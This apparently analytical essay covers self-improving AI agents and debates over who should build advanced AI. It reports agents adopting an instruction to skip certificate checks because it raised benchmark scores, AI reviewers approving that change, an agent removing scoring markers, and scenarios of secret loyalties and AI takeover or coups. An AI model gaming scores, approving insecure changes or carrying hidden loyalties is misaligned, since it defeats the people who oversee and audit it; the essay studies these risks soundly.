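| Further practice | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same contaminated tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
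| The clean version of those tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tasks didn't help because code that skips the check still works on a genuine website. The flaw didn't lower scores, so nothing in the process favoured removing it. The security benchmark included a certificate task, but the task never mentioned secure web addresses, and the agents often passed it without using the bad instruction. Only tasks written by someone who already knew about the flaw made much difference, and only Hyperagents deleted the instruction entirely.

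The flaw did not spread in every system. The original Darwin Gödel Machine includes an instruction for its diagnosing model to propose general improvements and avoid changes that suit one task. In preliminary runs, this instruction kept the system from building the kind of tool that would have carried the flaw, so Roesner and Kohno changed it in order to study the attack. Even then, Sonnet 4.5 did not make skipping the check the default in that system, though it did in the other two. The original instruction, which people wrote into the first version apparently without thinking of security, had protected later versions. The experiment supports the argument from copying, but it is not evidence for goal-keeping, because an insecure coding habit is much less than a goal and none of these systems acted to preserve it.

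### Traits in training data

Anyone who reads the code can find that instruction. A trait in a model's weights is harder to find, and since 2025 researchers have found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to say that its favourite animal was the cat.

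Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found a similar effect in ordinary language. Their teacher model, told to love a certain animal, reworded text without changing its meaning. Training on the reworded text raised the student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference could rise even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Gisler and colleagues conclude that a laboratory can't catch such a trait by inspecting the content of the training data. It could still catch the trait by testing the student, if someone thought to look for it.

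The effect in the number experiment is fragile. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with small open models and a common shortcut called LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. The effect appeared only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% with no instructions.

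So this may be a poor way to pass goals down through many generations of large models. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models. A fondness for wolves is also much simpler than a goal that guides long plans.

### Measuring drift from the first version

A laboratory could also compare each version with the first and stop if they differed too much. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure for this, the Goal Drift Index. It combines how much the current version's answers differ from the original's in meaning, overall spread, format and vocabulary.

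$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,M + 0.29\,D + 0.21\,F + 0.12\,V$$

They set the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 from a small trial. They had an eight-billion-parameter model improve its answers to 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and factual questions, for up to 20 rounds each. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35, rising at first and levelling off after three to five rounds. The quality scores for programming and mathematics rose by 18.3% and 16.8%, but the score for truthfulness rose by only 3.8%. The factual answers broke the rules 170 times, mostly by making things up.

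These figures are weak evidence about whether goals stayed the same. The index measures changes in text, so a program registers drift when it corrects a wrong answer but not when it keeps repeating one. A complete change of format alone would use up nearly half the permitted drift. Runs also stopped when drift passed the threshold, which partly explains why the average stayed below it. The paper is also unreliable on how many tasks settled down, reporting 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

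Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing later versions with the first can't reveal whether the first had the wrong goals. If it did, a perfect score would mean that every successor had inherited those goals. They also doubt that human oversight would remain effective against a very capable or deceptive system.

### When AI does the correcting

Whether retraining can correct later versions depends on who writes the data, grades the answers and approves the changes. AI systems already do part of this work in laboratories. Each time AI takes over another part, people lose a chance to correct the next version, unless they check the AI's decisions as well as its results.

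SICA, the coding agent that practises on programming tasks, shows some of what can go wrong. A committee of three AI reviewers examines each change it proposes to itself. When Roesner and Kohno gave it the contaminated tasks, all three reviewers endorsed a "universal and unconditional" rule to skip the certificate check, because skipping it raised the score. In another run, with a stronger model, the agent itself called the practice a "security anti-pattern" and proposed going back to a safer rule. The committee asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction to skip the check stayed in place.

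Adding a reviewer whose only job was security helped, but not until the second generation. In the first, the reviewer judged the change safe because it applied only to tests, and half of the solutions to ordinary tasks were insecure. In the second, it rejected the change, and all the solutions were safe. Roesner and Kohno suggest giving such a reviewer a veto that doesn't depend on the benchmark score. That would remove the pressure to approve, though someone would still have to decide what the reviewer looks for.

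The problem gets harder when a system can change how it improves itself. Pu and colleagues warn that such changes can invalidate earlier safety checks and weaken the procedures people use to audit a system or undo its changes. They cite a survey by Chen and colleagues that found only limited evidence of successful repair across successive versions. A laboratory that confirmed version 10 was safe would need to check again if version 11 changed how the system accepted rewrites.

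This reply supports a claim about a later version, not the first. If people check and retrain each model up to version 40, and AI systems handle everything after that, then version 40 is in the position Yudkowsky gave the seed. Its goals might persist because it defends them or because nobody removes them, or they might drift through a series of small errors. Its makers would also face the problem of structure, since they would need version 40 to accept correction after it had become able to refuse. But unlike the builders of a seed AI in a hard takeoff, they would have 39 earlier versions to learn from.

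## A small team or public control: the argument of 2000 to 2008

The first version of a seed AI may settle the goals of later ones, so it matters who builds it. In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted almost any willing programmer to take part. A small group would write the core of the system and give the code away, and an industry would grow around it, as one had around the free operating system Linux. The industry would sell AI that helps people write and debug software. Firms would pay for it because it cut their costs, and their money and improvements would bring the technology closer to a program that could rewrite itself. Yudkowsky doubted that a private team could move fast enough. He wanted to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, might come first and let someone destroy humanity.

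He dropped most of this after July 2000, when the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now MIRI) was founded. He thought he now understood seed AI well enough that building it might take far fewer resources than he had supposed. Under the new plan, a private research team would build the seed AI directly, in three stages, and the open-source plan became a fallback if the problem proved harder. He gave cost as the main reason for the change and did not argue that open code was dangerous.

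He had already made the project less conspicuous for political reasons. He had once planned to run the final program on computers all over the Internet, but gave up the idea largely because it would tempt governments to regulate and the public to protest. He also advised supporters to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed. He told them to keep copies of their work in several countries, to be prepared to move the project to Australia or China, and to bear in mind that they might have to go underground.

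### The case against a committee

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky explained why he expected even well-meant regulation to do harm. By "Friendly AI" he meant AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. He argued that as computers get faster each year, researchers need less intelligence to create an AI at all, until eventually the best existing project can do it. The first AI would therefore come from the most capable researchers, who would also be the most likely to handle the problem of making it Friendly.

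A review board could help only where a leading project was less competent than the board, and it would impose its ideas on all the other projects too. Yudkowsky expected a committee to enforce whatever sounded most plausible. Every proposal he had heard was for a supposedly "unbreakable" or "nonremovable" feature, in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. His own design relied on an AI that could correct its makers' mistakes about its goals, and he thought a regulator would see that ability as a loophole.

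Yudkowsky also argued that inspectors can't check the properties that matter. Under one nanotechnology guideline, a self-copying machine should encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. An inspector can check for this encryption, but not whether programmers were honest with themselves when they explained their moral reasoning to an AI. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring well-organised code, which would mostly produce code that looks well organised.

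The point about inspection is a good one even if officials are competent, but it also weakens the case for the small team. If outsiders can't verify that a project is safe, they can only trust the team's assurances, and people who are fooling themselves are unlikely to notice.

The claim that the ablest researchers will be the safest has a different problem, since a team might get ahead by skipping the safety work. Yudkowsky answered that a team would gain little by this, because he expected Friendliness to take at most about a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI. He conceded that this would change if computing power became so plentiful that people could breed an AI by trial and error. Any project that skipped the safety work would then win, and humanity might survive ten leading projects "but not a hundred". For example, if each project had an independent 5% chance of skipping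 it, the chance that none did would be about 60% with ten projects and 0.6% with a hundred.

The argument also assumes that talent matters more than money. Yudkowsky wrote that if differences in funding mattered more, safety would depend on how widely researchers understood and accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. Instead of regulation, he recommended "selective support", which meant funding and speeding up the projects one thinks are safest. Unlike a law, which needs a majority to pass, such support starts to help with the first donation.

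### Who will own the computers?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected that researchers would not control the most powerful AIs. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), he agreed that the breakthroughs would come from individuals, many of them well-meaning. But their ideas would reach wealthy organisations, because researchers publish their work, do it for hire or sell it. Governments might also seize their work, as they did with some research on cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on computers that cost $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks, and whoever owned the expensive computers would decide what the AIs learned to value. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power.

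Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement, working through elected government, could force these organisations to protect everyone's interests. He called on government to regulate AI, not to build it, through an agency that would monitor development and enforce rules, much as governments already restrain companies that make dangerous cars or pollute rivers. But governments were among the builders he wanted to restrain, which raises the question of how a government agency would control a military project. Hibbard's answer was that an alert public would have to control the government.

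Yudkowsky replied within a day, in the mailing-list thread *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Yudkowsky, 2003). He thought Hibbard was worried about the wrong danger. Anyone who knew how to give an AI whatever values they liked would also know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity, so there was "nothing to fight over". The hard part was making an AI that held any intended values at all. A company that set out to build a profit-maximising superintelligence would not rule the world, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said". Yudkowsky feared that people might use very large computers to produce an AI by brute force, without understanding it. He knew of no guidelines that would keep a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

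This reply rests partly on Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone able to master the art of building a moral mind would use it for something "so small and mean". He offered no evidence that technical depth and public spirit go together. The danger of accidents is also not enough by itself to argue against regulation. Governments regulate aircraft because of accidents, even though no airline wants a crash. To rule out regulation of AI, Yudkowsky also had to assume that officials can't tell a safe design from an unsafe one.

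He listed that as one of six assumptions that he attributed to Hibbard and rejected. Others were that everyone has much the same AI, that all of it improves at about the same rate, and that no AI is "first" in any important sense. In the same thread, Hibbard protested that he had never called safe AI easy to build. But he did believe that powerful organisations would always get the essential algorithms, since nobody had ever kept an important algorithm secret for long. He also saw no alternative to asking officials to judge whether AI was safe, as they already did for nuclear reactors. The comparison is imperfect, because reactor inspectors can rely on a settled theory of how reactors fail.

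Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher on the list, thought the argument was really about how quickly AI would improve itself. Yudkowsky had already more or less agreed, having written that he might leave AIs incapable of rapid self-improvement to "ordinary politics". Hibbard replied to Goertzel that decades might pass before the first truly intelligent machines, and that an explosive rise in intelligence would come years or decades after them. He predicted that the public would be frightened long before that rise, and that politicians would act.

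They also disagreed about democracy. Yudkowsky wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Another member of the list, Samantha Atkins, said that most Americans barely understood simple algebra. This reminded Hibbard of the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who claimed to serve humanity and had contempt for ordinary people. Yudkowsky may well have been right about Congress's competence, but that doesn't explain what would entitle a few programmers to act for everyone else. The following year he proposed having the AI work out what people would want on reflection, partly to make the programmers' own opinions matter less.

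### "Name one specific regulation"

On 26 May 2003, Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no advocate of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to make a good outcome more likely. Three days later Hibbard posted a draft, after warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement.

The one-sentence rule required any machine that learns, and that can carry out at least *N* mathematical operations a second, to start with human happiness as its only reward. Experts on human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its output would serve as the reward. Hibbard guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵, 25 times the speed of a large computing centre that he gave as an example. Weather forecasting and other harmless uses above the limit would be exempt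 or could apply for an exemption.

Most of the draft dealt with enforcement, for which Hibbard described a strict version and a looser one:

- Under the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and could develop several competing designs at once.
- Under the looser version, private projects could also get licences. Inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the design was safe.

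Hibbard had set out to have the government regulate AI, but both versions of his draft also had the government build it, and the strict version gave the government a monopoly.

To catch illegal projects, he proposed to watch chips and people. Chips are everywhere, but few factories make them. Manufacturers could build a lock into every fast chip that would shut the chip down if it detected that it was in a large cluster that was working on a single problem and had no inspection certificate, or they could sell the fastest chips only to inspected computing centres. An ambitious project also needs many skilled people, some of whom will take bribes or inform on one another. Treaties would extend the system abroad, with an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

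Hibbard pointed out a serious weakness in his own proposal. A project might reach human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations a second, one ten-thousandth of his limit. As researchers find better algorithms, any fixed limit lets more dangerous systems through, and a regulator who keeps lowering it will catch more and more ordinary computers. The European Union nevertheless returned to the idea in its AI Act of 2024, which singles out models by the total computation used to train them.

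Yudkowsky replied in less than two hours, attacking the goal rather than the enforcement. As Hibbard quoted him the next day, the AI could satisfy the rule by drugging people into euphoria or replacing them with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The rule would seem to work until the AI had the power to do this. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn what human happiness consists of, including family, freedom, health and useful work. As an example, he said that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recorder.

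Hibbard's example seems to support the other side. He would refuse the tape recorder because he cares about his wife and not just about the sound, whereas his draft rewarded the AI for the sound. An AI could understand what makes people happy and still pursue whatever triggers its reward. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the scoring markers is a small-scale example.

Hibbard later changed the design so that people's expressions of agreement would teach the AI to recognise happiness. Developers now do something similar when they use people's judgements to train the program that grades a model. This lets people correct the measure, though an AI might still learn to produce agreement instead of happiness. Hibbard and Yudkowsky were still arguing in 2006, when Hibbard complained in *Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) that Yudkowsky had given specific examples of failure without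 showing that the problem was general.

Yudkowsky added that if he believed in passing regulations, he would ban Hibbard's design. Hibbard retorted that a ban on learning from rewards would make AI safe "by eliminating intelligence". Both had thought about the question for years, and each found the other's central idea disastrous. Their disagreement gives some support to Yudkowsky's fear that a law would lock in the wrong theory, at least if the law dictates an AI's goals. The fear applies less to the parts of Hibbard's draft that only control who may use how much computing power, since a regulator can enforce those without a theory of Friendliness.

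### Local and majoritarian strategies

In May 2006 Hibbard publicly asked Yudkowsky whether the Singularity Institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react (*A question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard, 2006). If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce the Institute's design except through government?

Yudkowsky came closest to an answer in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate, and argued that the behaviour of AI determines which strategies can work.

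| Strategy | Who has to cooperate | When it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One group with enough talent, will and money | A single Friendly AI is enough to protect people from all the others |
| Majoritarian | Most voters, legislators or countries | No single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of Friendly AIs can hold off the rest |
| Unanimous | Everyone | Never, in practice, because one defector is enough to ruin it |

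He thought a local strategy was usually the most practical. Raising $100 million is difficult, but it is vastly easier than changing global politics, which takes decades and a lot of luck. He still thought legislation could usefully require researchers to report their safety strategies, or penalise those whose AIs did damage, if the majoritarian conditions held.

But he expected what he called a first-mover effect, in which everything depends on the first AI to pass some threshold, such as self-sustaining improvement. This requires that the first AI could wipe out humanity if unfriendly, and could stop any hostile successor if Friendly. In one of his examples, two AIs are almost level. One solves protein folding three days before the other, develops working nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses those six hours to shut its rival down. Someone would have to get Friendly AI right on the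 first attempt, before anyone else built an AI less carefully, but they would only have to succeed once.

In a worse scenario, one AI could destroy humanity and no AI could stop people from building more. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. He thought this scenario unlikely but did not calculate its probability.

A blog review of the book, Bayesian Investor's *global catastrophic risks* (2008), found some of his claims about speed implausible but noted that the argument hardly needs them, since it requires only that whoever is first gains an important advantage. That seems right as a defence of the first-mover effect, but it weakens the case for a small team. The local strategy depends on a takeoff too fast for governments to respond. If a lead takes years to become decisive, they have time to regulate the leader or take the lead themselves.

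Yudkowsky also wrote that whether one AI could cause a global catastrophe is a fact of nature, which people can no more decide than they can the speed of light. His own scenario suggests otherwise. In it, the AI orders DNA from commercial laboratories, and people can decide how carefully laboratories check such orders. A superintelligence might find a way around these checks, but the damage an AI can do depends partly on how people have prepared.

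In the chapter, Yudkowsky allowed that sharp jumps in intelligence might never come. He thought it should then be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly, and that the work done for the harder case of sharp jumps would still be useful.

### Openness as a safeguard

In *Open Source AI* (about 2007), Hibbard took up the idea of open-source code, which Yudkowsky had dropped. Yudkowsky had wanted open code because it would attract free labour, but Hibbard wanted it to stop any small group from using AI to take dictatorial control over everyone else.

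Hibbard argued that the designers of a superhuman AI, and the people who pay for it, act as agents for all of humanity, whether or not they want to. An agent may serve himself at the expense of the people he represents, and the usual protection is to let those people see what he is doing. Publication also helps people find mistakes. Hibbard doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly as it changed. Even if someone produced a proof, he thought outsiders would be the best people to find errors in it and to check that the design met its assumptions.

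Open designs would also be available to malicious and incompetent people. Hibbard replied that competent, well-meaning people would have to build AI first, and that their AIs would then restrain the others. He was confident that this would happen, because democratic governments had far more resources than anyone else and progress would be slow enough for them to respond. His argument therefore relied on its own version of a first-mover effect, with democratic governments moving first.

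He accepted that secrecy had probably been wise for nuclear and biological weapons, but thought AI was different. An elite has reasons not to use such weapons, because it would destroy wealth and lose legitimacy. If it used AI selfishly, it would grow richer and stronger, and could also use the AI to stop anyone else from building one. This is his best argument against the small team, and it applies even if the members are decent people, because it concerns what their position would allow them to do.

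Hibbard's evidence that openness brings out the best in people was his experience with Vis5D, a program for displaying scientific data in three dimensions that he had released in 1989. None of his fears about releasing it came true. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. Vis5D is also a weak test, because a tool for drawing weather maps offers little to anyone who wants power. Publishing a modern AI reveals less about it than Hibbard could have expected, because nobody can read weights the way they can read source code. But outsiders can test and retrain a published model much more freely than one a company keeps private.

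### What has happened since

As Hibbard predicted, the leading AI systems run on machines that cost billions of dollars and belong to large organisations. The $100 million that Yudkowsky gave as an example of local funding would have bought a fiftieth of one of Hibbard's $5 billion computers. But Hibbard expected democratic governments to win the race because they had the most resources, and companies are ahead. His claim that owners would build AIs to serve the owners' aims is harder to check. Companies do decide what behaviour to train for, but no one has built the pure profit-maximiser he feared.

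He also predicted the pace of events well. He expected people to get to know weaker AIs first, through machines they could talk to, and political debate to follow. Regulation became a serious issue about two decades after he wrote that the need for it was decades away. He was less accurate about the technology. He thought a machine couldn't reason about horses without having seen, heard, smelled and touched them, but language models learned to do a great deal from text alone.

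Yudkowsky's institute did not build a seed AI by 2010 or afterwards. In one respect, the 1999 plan he abandoned was a better forecast than the plan that replaced it, because programming tools did become a product that funds further AI development. No hard takeoff has happened. That doesn't refute him, because he expected one only after a threshold that perhaps no system has reached. But years of visible progress have given governments time to act, which his strategy assumed they would not have. He has also lost faith that even a careful small team could safely build it first. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

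In 2008 he warned that neural networks are opaque, and that the "nightmare scenario" was a stock of powerful, public techniques that could produce AI but not Friendly AI. The warning has held up well, since neural networks now dominate the field and nobody yet knows whether developers can make them reliably safe. Their opacity is also a problem for Hibbard, because his inspectors would have to judge designs that even their designers don't fully understand.

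Both men were partly right about who would build powerful AI. Hibbard predicted that rich organisations would build it, and Yudkowsky predicted that people with enough computing power could succeed without deeply understanding what they were making. Yudkowsky's prediction undermines his own case against regulation, which relied on talent mattering more than money. Talent still counts, and large laboratories employ many of the best researchers, but no team can keep the lead without an enormous budget. By Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2001, safety then depends on how many of those laboratories have a workable theory of Friendliness and accept that they need one.

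## Who should build it now: companies, a state, an international body or no one

In August 2003, less than three months after Hibbard posted his draft law, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg tried to work out who would be able to build a seed AI and who would try to stop them. In *Is this safe/prudent?*, a message to a mailing list about future technology, Sandberg (2003) reduced the problem to three yes-or-no questions. Can an AI improve itself rapidly? Is the threshold high, so that getting started takes an enormous effort rather than the right small program? Would the resulting AI change the world a great deal? The answers combine into eight scenarios.

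| Scenario | Rapid self-improvement? | High threshold? | Large effect? | Who can build it, and what happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | AI advances step by step and never becomes very intelligent |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Superintelligence is possible, but only with a broad base of research |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Any progress takes a huge push, with little reward |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | A huge push would pay off, but people who believe they are in scenario 3 won't make it |
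| 5 | Yes | No | No | Small groups can succeed, and the world changes only a little |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Small groups can succeed, and any of them may launch something dangerous |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | Only state-sized projects succeed, with modest results |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A state-sized project wins, and the result changes the world |

Partway through, Sandberg changed the meaning of the last question. Governments respond to how powerful they think AI will be, so AI's perceived effect matters more than its real effect for predicting policy.

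In scenario 8, he expected people to call for one central project and to discourage all others. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had already argued for this in its own field, where it wanted a single international project to succeed first and then give everyone safe, restricted machines. Scenario 6 was his nightmare, because amateurs, companies and states could all be trying while a central authority was still being set up. If governments came to believe in a cheap and powerful seed, he thought they would treat AI research like homemade bioweapons: "Expect marines kicking in doors." The situation is calmer if the threshold is high, because governments then have to worry only about other governments.

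Sandberg also concluded that people who believed in a cheap seed would mostly keep quiet about it, and that some were probably already at work in cellars. The companies now building AI instead publish warnings about their own products. That makes more sense if the threshold is high, since a company can't hide a project that needs billions and has to persuade investors that the result will be powerful.

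### Which scenario the present resembles

Spending by the largest technology companies suggests that building a seed AI would be very expensive. By late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, equipment and energy. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, while the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or some $30 billion in today's money. Much of the new capacity will serve customers rather than research, so these sums overstate the cost of self-improvement, but that cost is still far beyond any amateur's budget.

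A small group can improve the scaffold around a model, but replacing the model itself still takes a project on the scale of scenarios 7 and 8. A full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own scaffold, cost about $22,000, but that money paid for the use of a language model that a large company had trained at vastly greater expense. So far, the effects of improving scaffolds have been modest, as in scenario 5.

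The cost of building a seed AI will probably fall, so high cost is likely to keep the number of builders small only for a while. Suppose it costs $10 billion today to reach some level of ability, and better methods and chips cut that cost to a third each year. It would cost about $41 million after five years and about $170,000 after ten. Nobody knows how fast the cost of self-improvement will actually fall, or whether a latecomer could do much harm in a world that already contained far more capable systems.

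Perceptions have changed more than anything else in Sandberg's table. He wrote in 2003 that the field was clear because policymakers were unaware of seed AI or thought it unlikely. In September 2026, US Senator Adam Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) described developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Three months later, he introduced a bill to license advanced models. Washington now behaves as if it were in scenario 8, although no evidence yet establishes that rapid self-improvement is possible.

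### Companies under voluntary rules

Companies are already building AI that helps to build AI, so the simplest policy is to let them continue and hold them to their promises. In the United States, the main promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that developers have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to do so. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that deadline.

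The best argument for this arrangement is speed. The deadline for auditors falls three months after the signing, and no legislature works that fast. The companies also employ the people who know what to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is one reason for outsiders to check it. The company plans to bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

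Having several companies also spreads power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes this argument for commercial competition, which it says also drives progress and gives people choice.

But competition also makes promises hard to keep. A company that stops to check a model before letting it work on its successor loses ground to one that doesn't, and under a voluntary rule it can drop the check if it falls too far behind. A well-meaning company can't solve this alone, because its caution does little good if a careless rival takes the lead.

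Recent events also cast doubt on how voluntary these rules are. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI planned a broad launch of GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, first gave it only to a small group of partners. The administration approved the broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this amounts to government approval, because OpenAI had just seen the administration use export controls against Anthropic. Senator Mark R. Warner (2026) and four Democratic colleagues complained in August that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque. The government can act quickly without a new law, but if its standards are unknown, companies can't plan around them and the public can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had annoyed them.

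### A national project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The programme would race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. The government would give long contracts and funding to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, rather than mainly run its own laboratory.

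Supporters of a national project can argue that a government will step in anyway. According to *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a post on LessWrong, the armed forces of a powerful country would have to be "very naive" to leave such research in private hands indefinitely. If so, a planned takeover would be better than a hurried one. A government can also guard a model's weights against foreign spies better than a company can. And if the project merged the leading American laboratories, they would no longer have to race each other, and could use some of their lead over foreign rivals to work on safety.

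This last benefit depends on how rivals react. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that if one country were about to build a superintelligence, other states would try to stop it. The project might succeed and leave them at that country's mercy, or its makers might lose control and endanger everyone. Rivals would find either outcome intolerable, so they would have reason to wreck the project first. They could start with cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they expect the threat to deter any state from racing for dominance.

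The deterrent works only if rivals can find the project. The LessWrong discussion quotes imaginary orders from a US president that the economist James Miller wrote for *Singularity Rising* (2012). In one, China's entire seed AI programme is twenty software engineers, so spies can't penetrate it. Mutual inspection would fail too, because each side would show the other a fake programme. In another, the Chinese project is large enough to locate, so the president has it bombed. Whether a rival can find and attack a project therefore depends on how large the project has to be. Present data centres are targets because they draw as much electricity as cities and can't be hidden in a submarine, where Miller's president puts the American team.

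Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought raised a different objection, which doesn't depend on rivalry between countries. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they argued that a merger would concentrate power, because a single project would have no rivals at its own level to expose its abuses or compete for its customers. They found the effect on the race with China much less clear, since a merger might either slow the race or make China try harder. They tentatively concluded that merging the projects would do more harm than good.

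Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden went further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), arguing that a leader who controlled capable enough AI could seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. In the past, some of those people could refuse. AI systems might also have secret loyalties to one person and pass these on to the systems they help to build. The coding flaw that Roesner and Kohno's systems inherited suggests how this might happen, though nobody has shown that a loyalty would last in the same way. The head of a company with a large enough lead could also seize power with AI, and a national project increases the danger by removing the other companies.

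### One international project

Some of these objections disappear if the rivals build the AI together. Good suggested in the 1960s that the machine should belong to the United Nations. A more detailed proposal, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023), would create a Multinational AGI Consortium and place a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere else. Its members would share the benefits and oversee it jointly, so no member would have reason to fear that another was about to build the AI first.

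One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that governments would reach agreement more easily than companies. Two states that deal with each other year after year can punish cheating and reward restraint, which is much harder for many private developers who may never deal with each other again. This is some reason to prefer a race between two national projects to one among twenty companies, if the national projects are a step towards a treaty.

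International projects can be slow. The idea for ITER, a fusion reactor, came from a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The members signed the agreement to build it in 2006, and in 2024 its managers postponed the start of research to 2034. But Hadshar and Will MacAskill, also at Forethought, found a faster precedent in Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communication satellites. Its founding members signed their agreements in August 1964, and it had a satellite in orbit the following April. It moved quickly because the United States supplied most of the technology. In return, the United States started with about 61% of the votes, since a member's votes depended on its investment. An AI project on the same model might be fast, but China would have to accept a minority share or develop a similar lead of its own.

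Members could also cheat. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that inspectors might have to catch "a few programmers in a few rooms running code". Forethought's worry about power would be most serious with a world monopoly, because it would have no rivals. Joint control gives some protection, since officials from hostile countries have strong reasons to watch each other. Sandberg suspected that once governments had built a body to hold a monopoly on one technology, they would be tempted to use it for others.

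### No one, for now

All three plans assume that some builder could control the result. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares deny this. Developers train a modern AI until it behaves well instead of writing its goals, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. They argue that, whatever its goals, an AI far more capable than people would have better uses for the world's resources than keeping people alive, and nobody could correct it after the first failure. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether the builder is a company, a democracy or the United Nations.

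Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the work. They would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, outlaw research into more efficient AI methods, and be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI turned the idea into a draft treaty in November 2025. Its main limits are these:

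- Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, which cost roughly half a million dollars, would have to register them and accept monitoring.
- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about twenty times as many.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and oversight.

The first two limits reinforce each other. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. An unregistered owner therefore could not easily exceed 10²⁴ operations before the rules were updated or inspectors noticed.

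Yudkowsky's position has changed a lot since his early plans. He once told supporters to prepare for an underground project, which is what inspectors would look for under the treaty he now proposes. He also challenged others to name specific, enforceable rules, and his own institute has since written several. He still expects the first superintelligence to decide everything, but he no longer expects a careful team to get it right.

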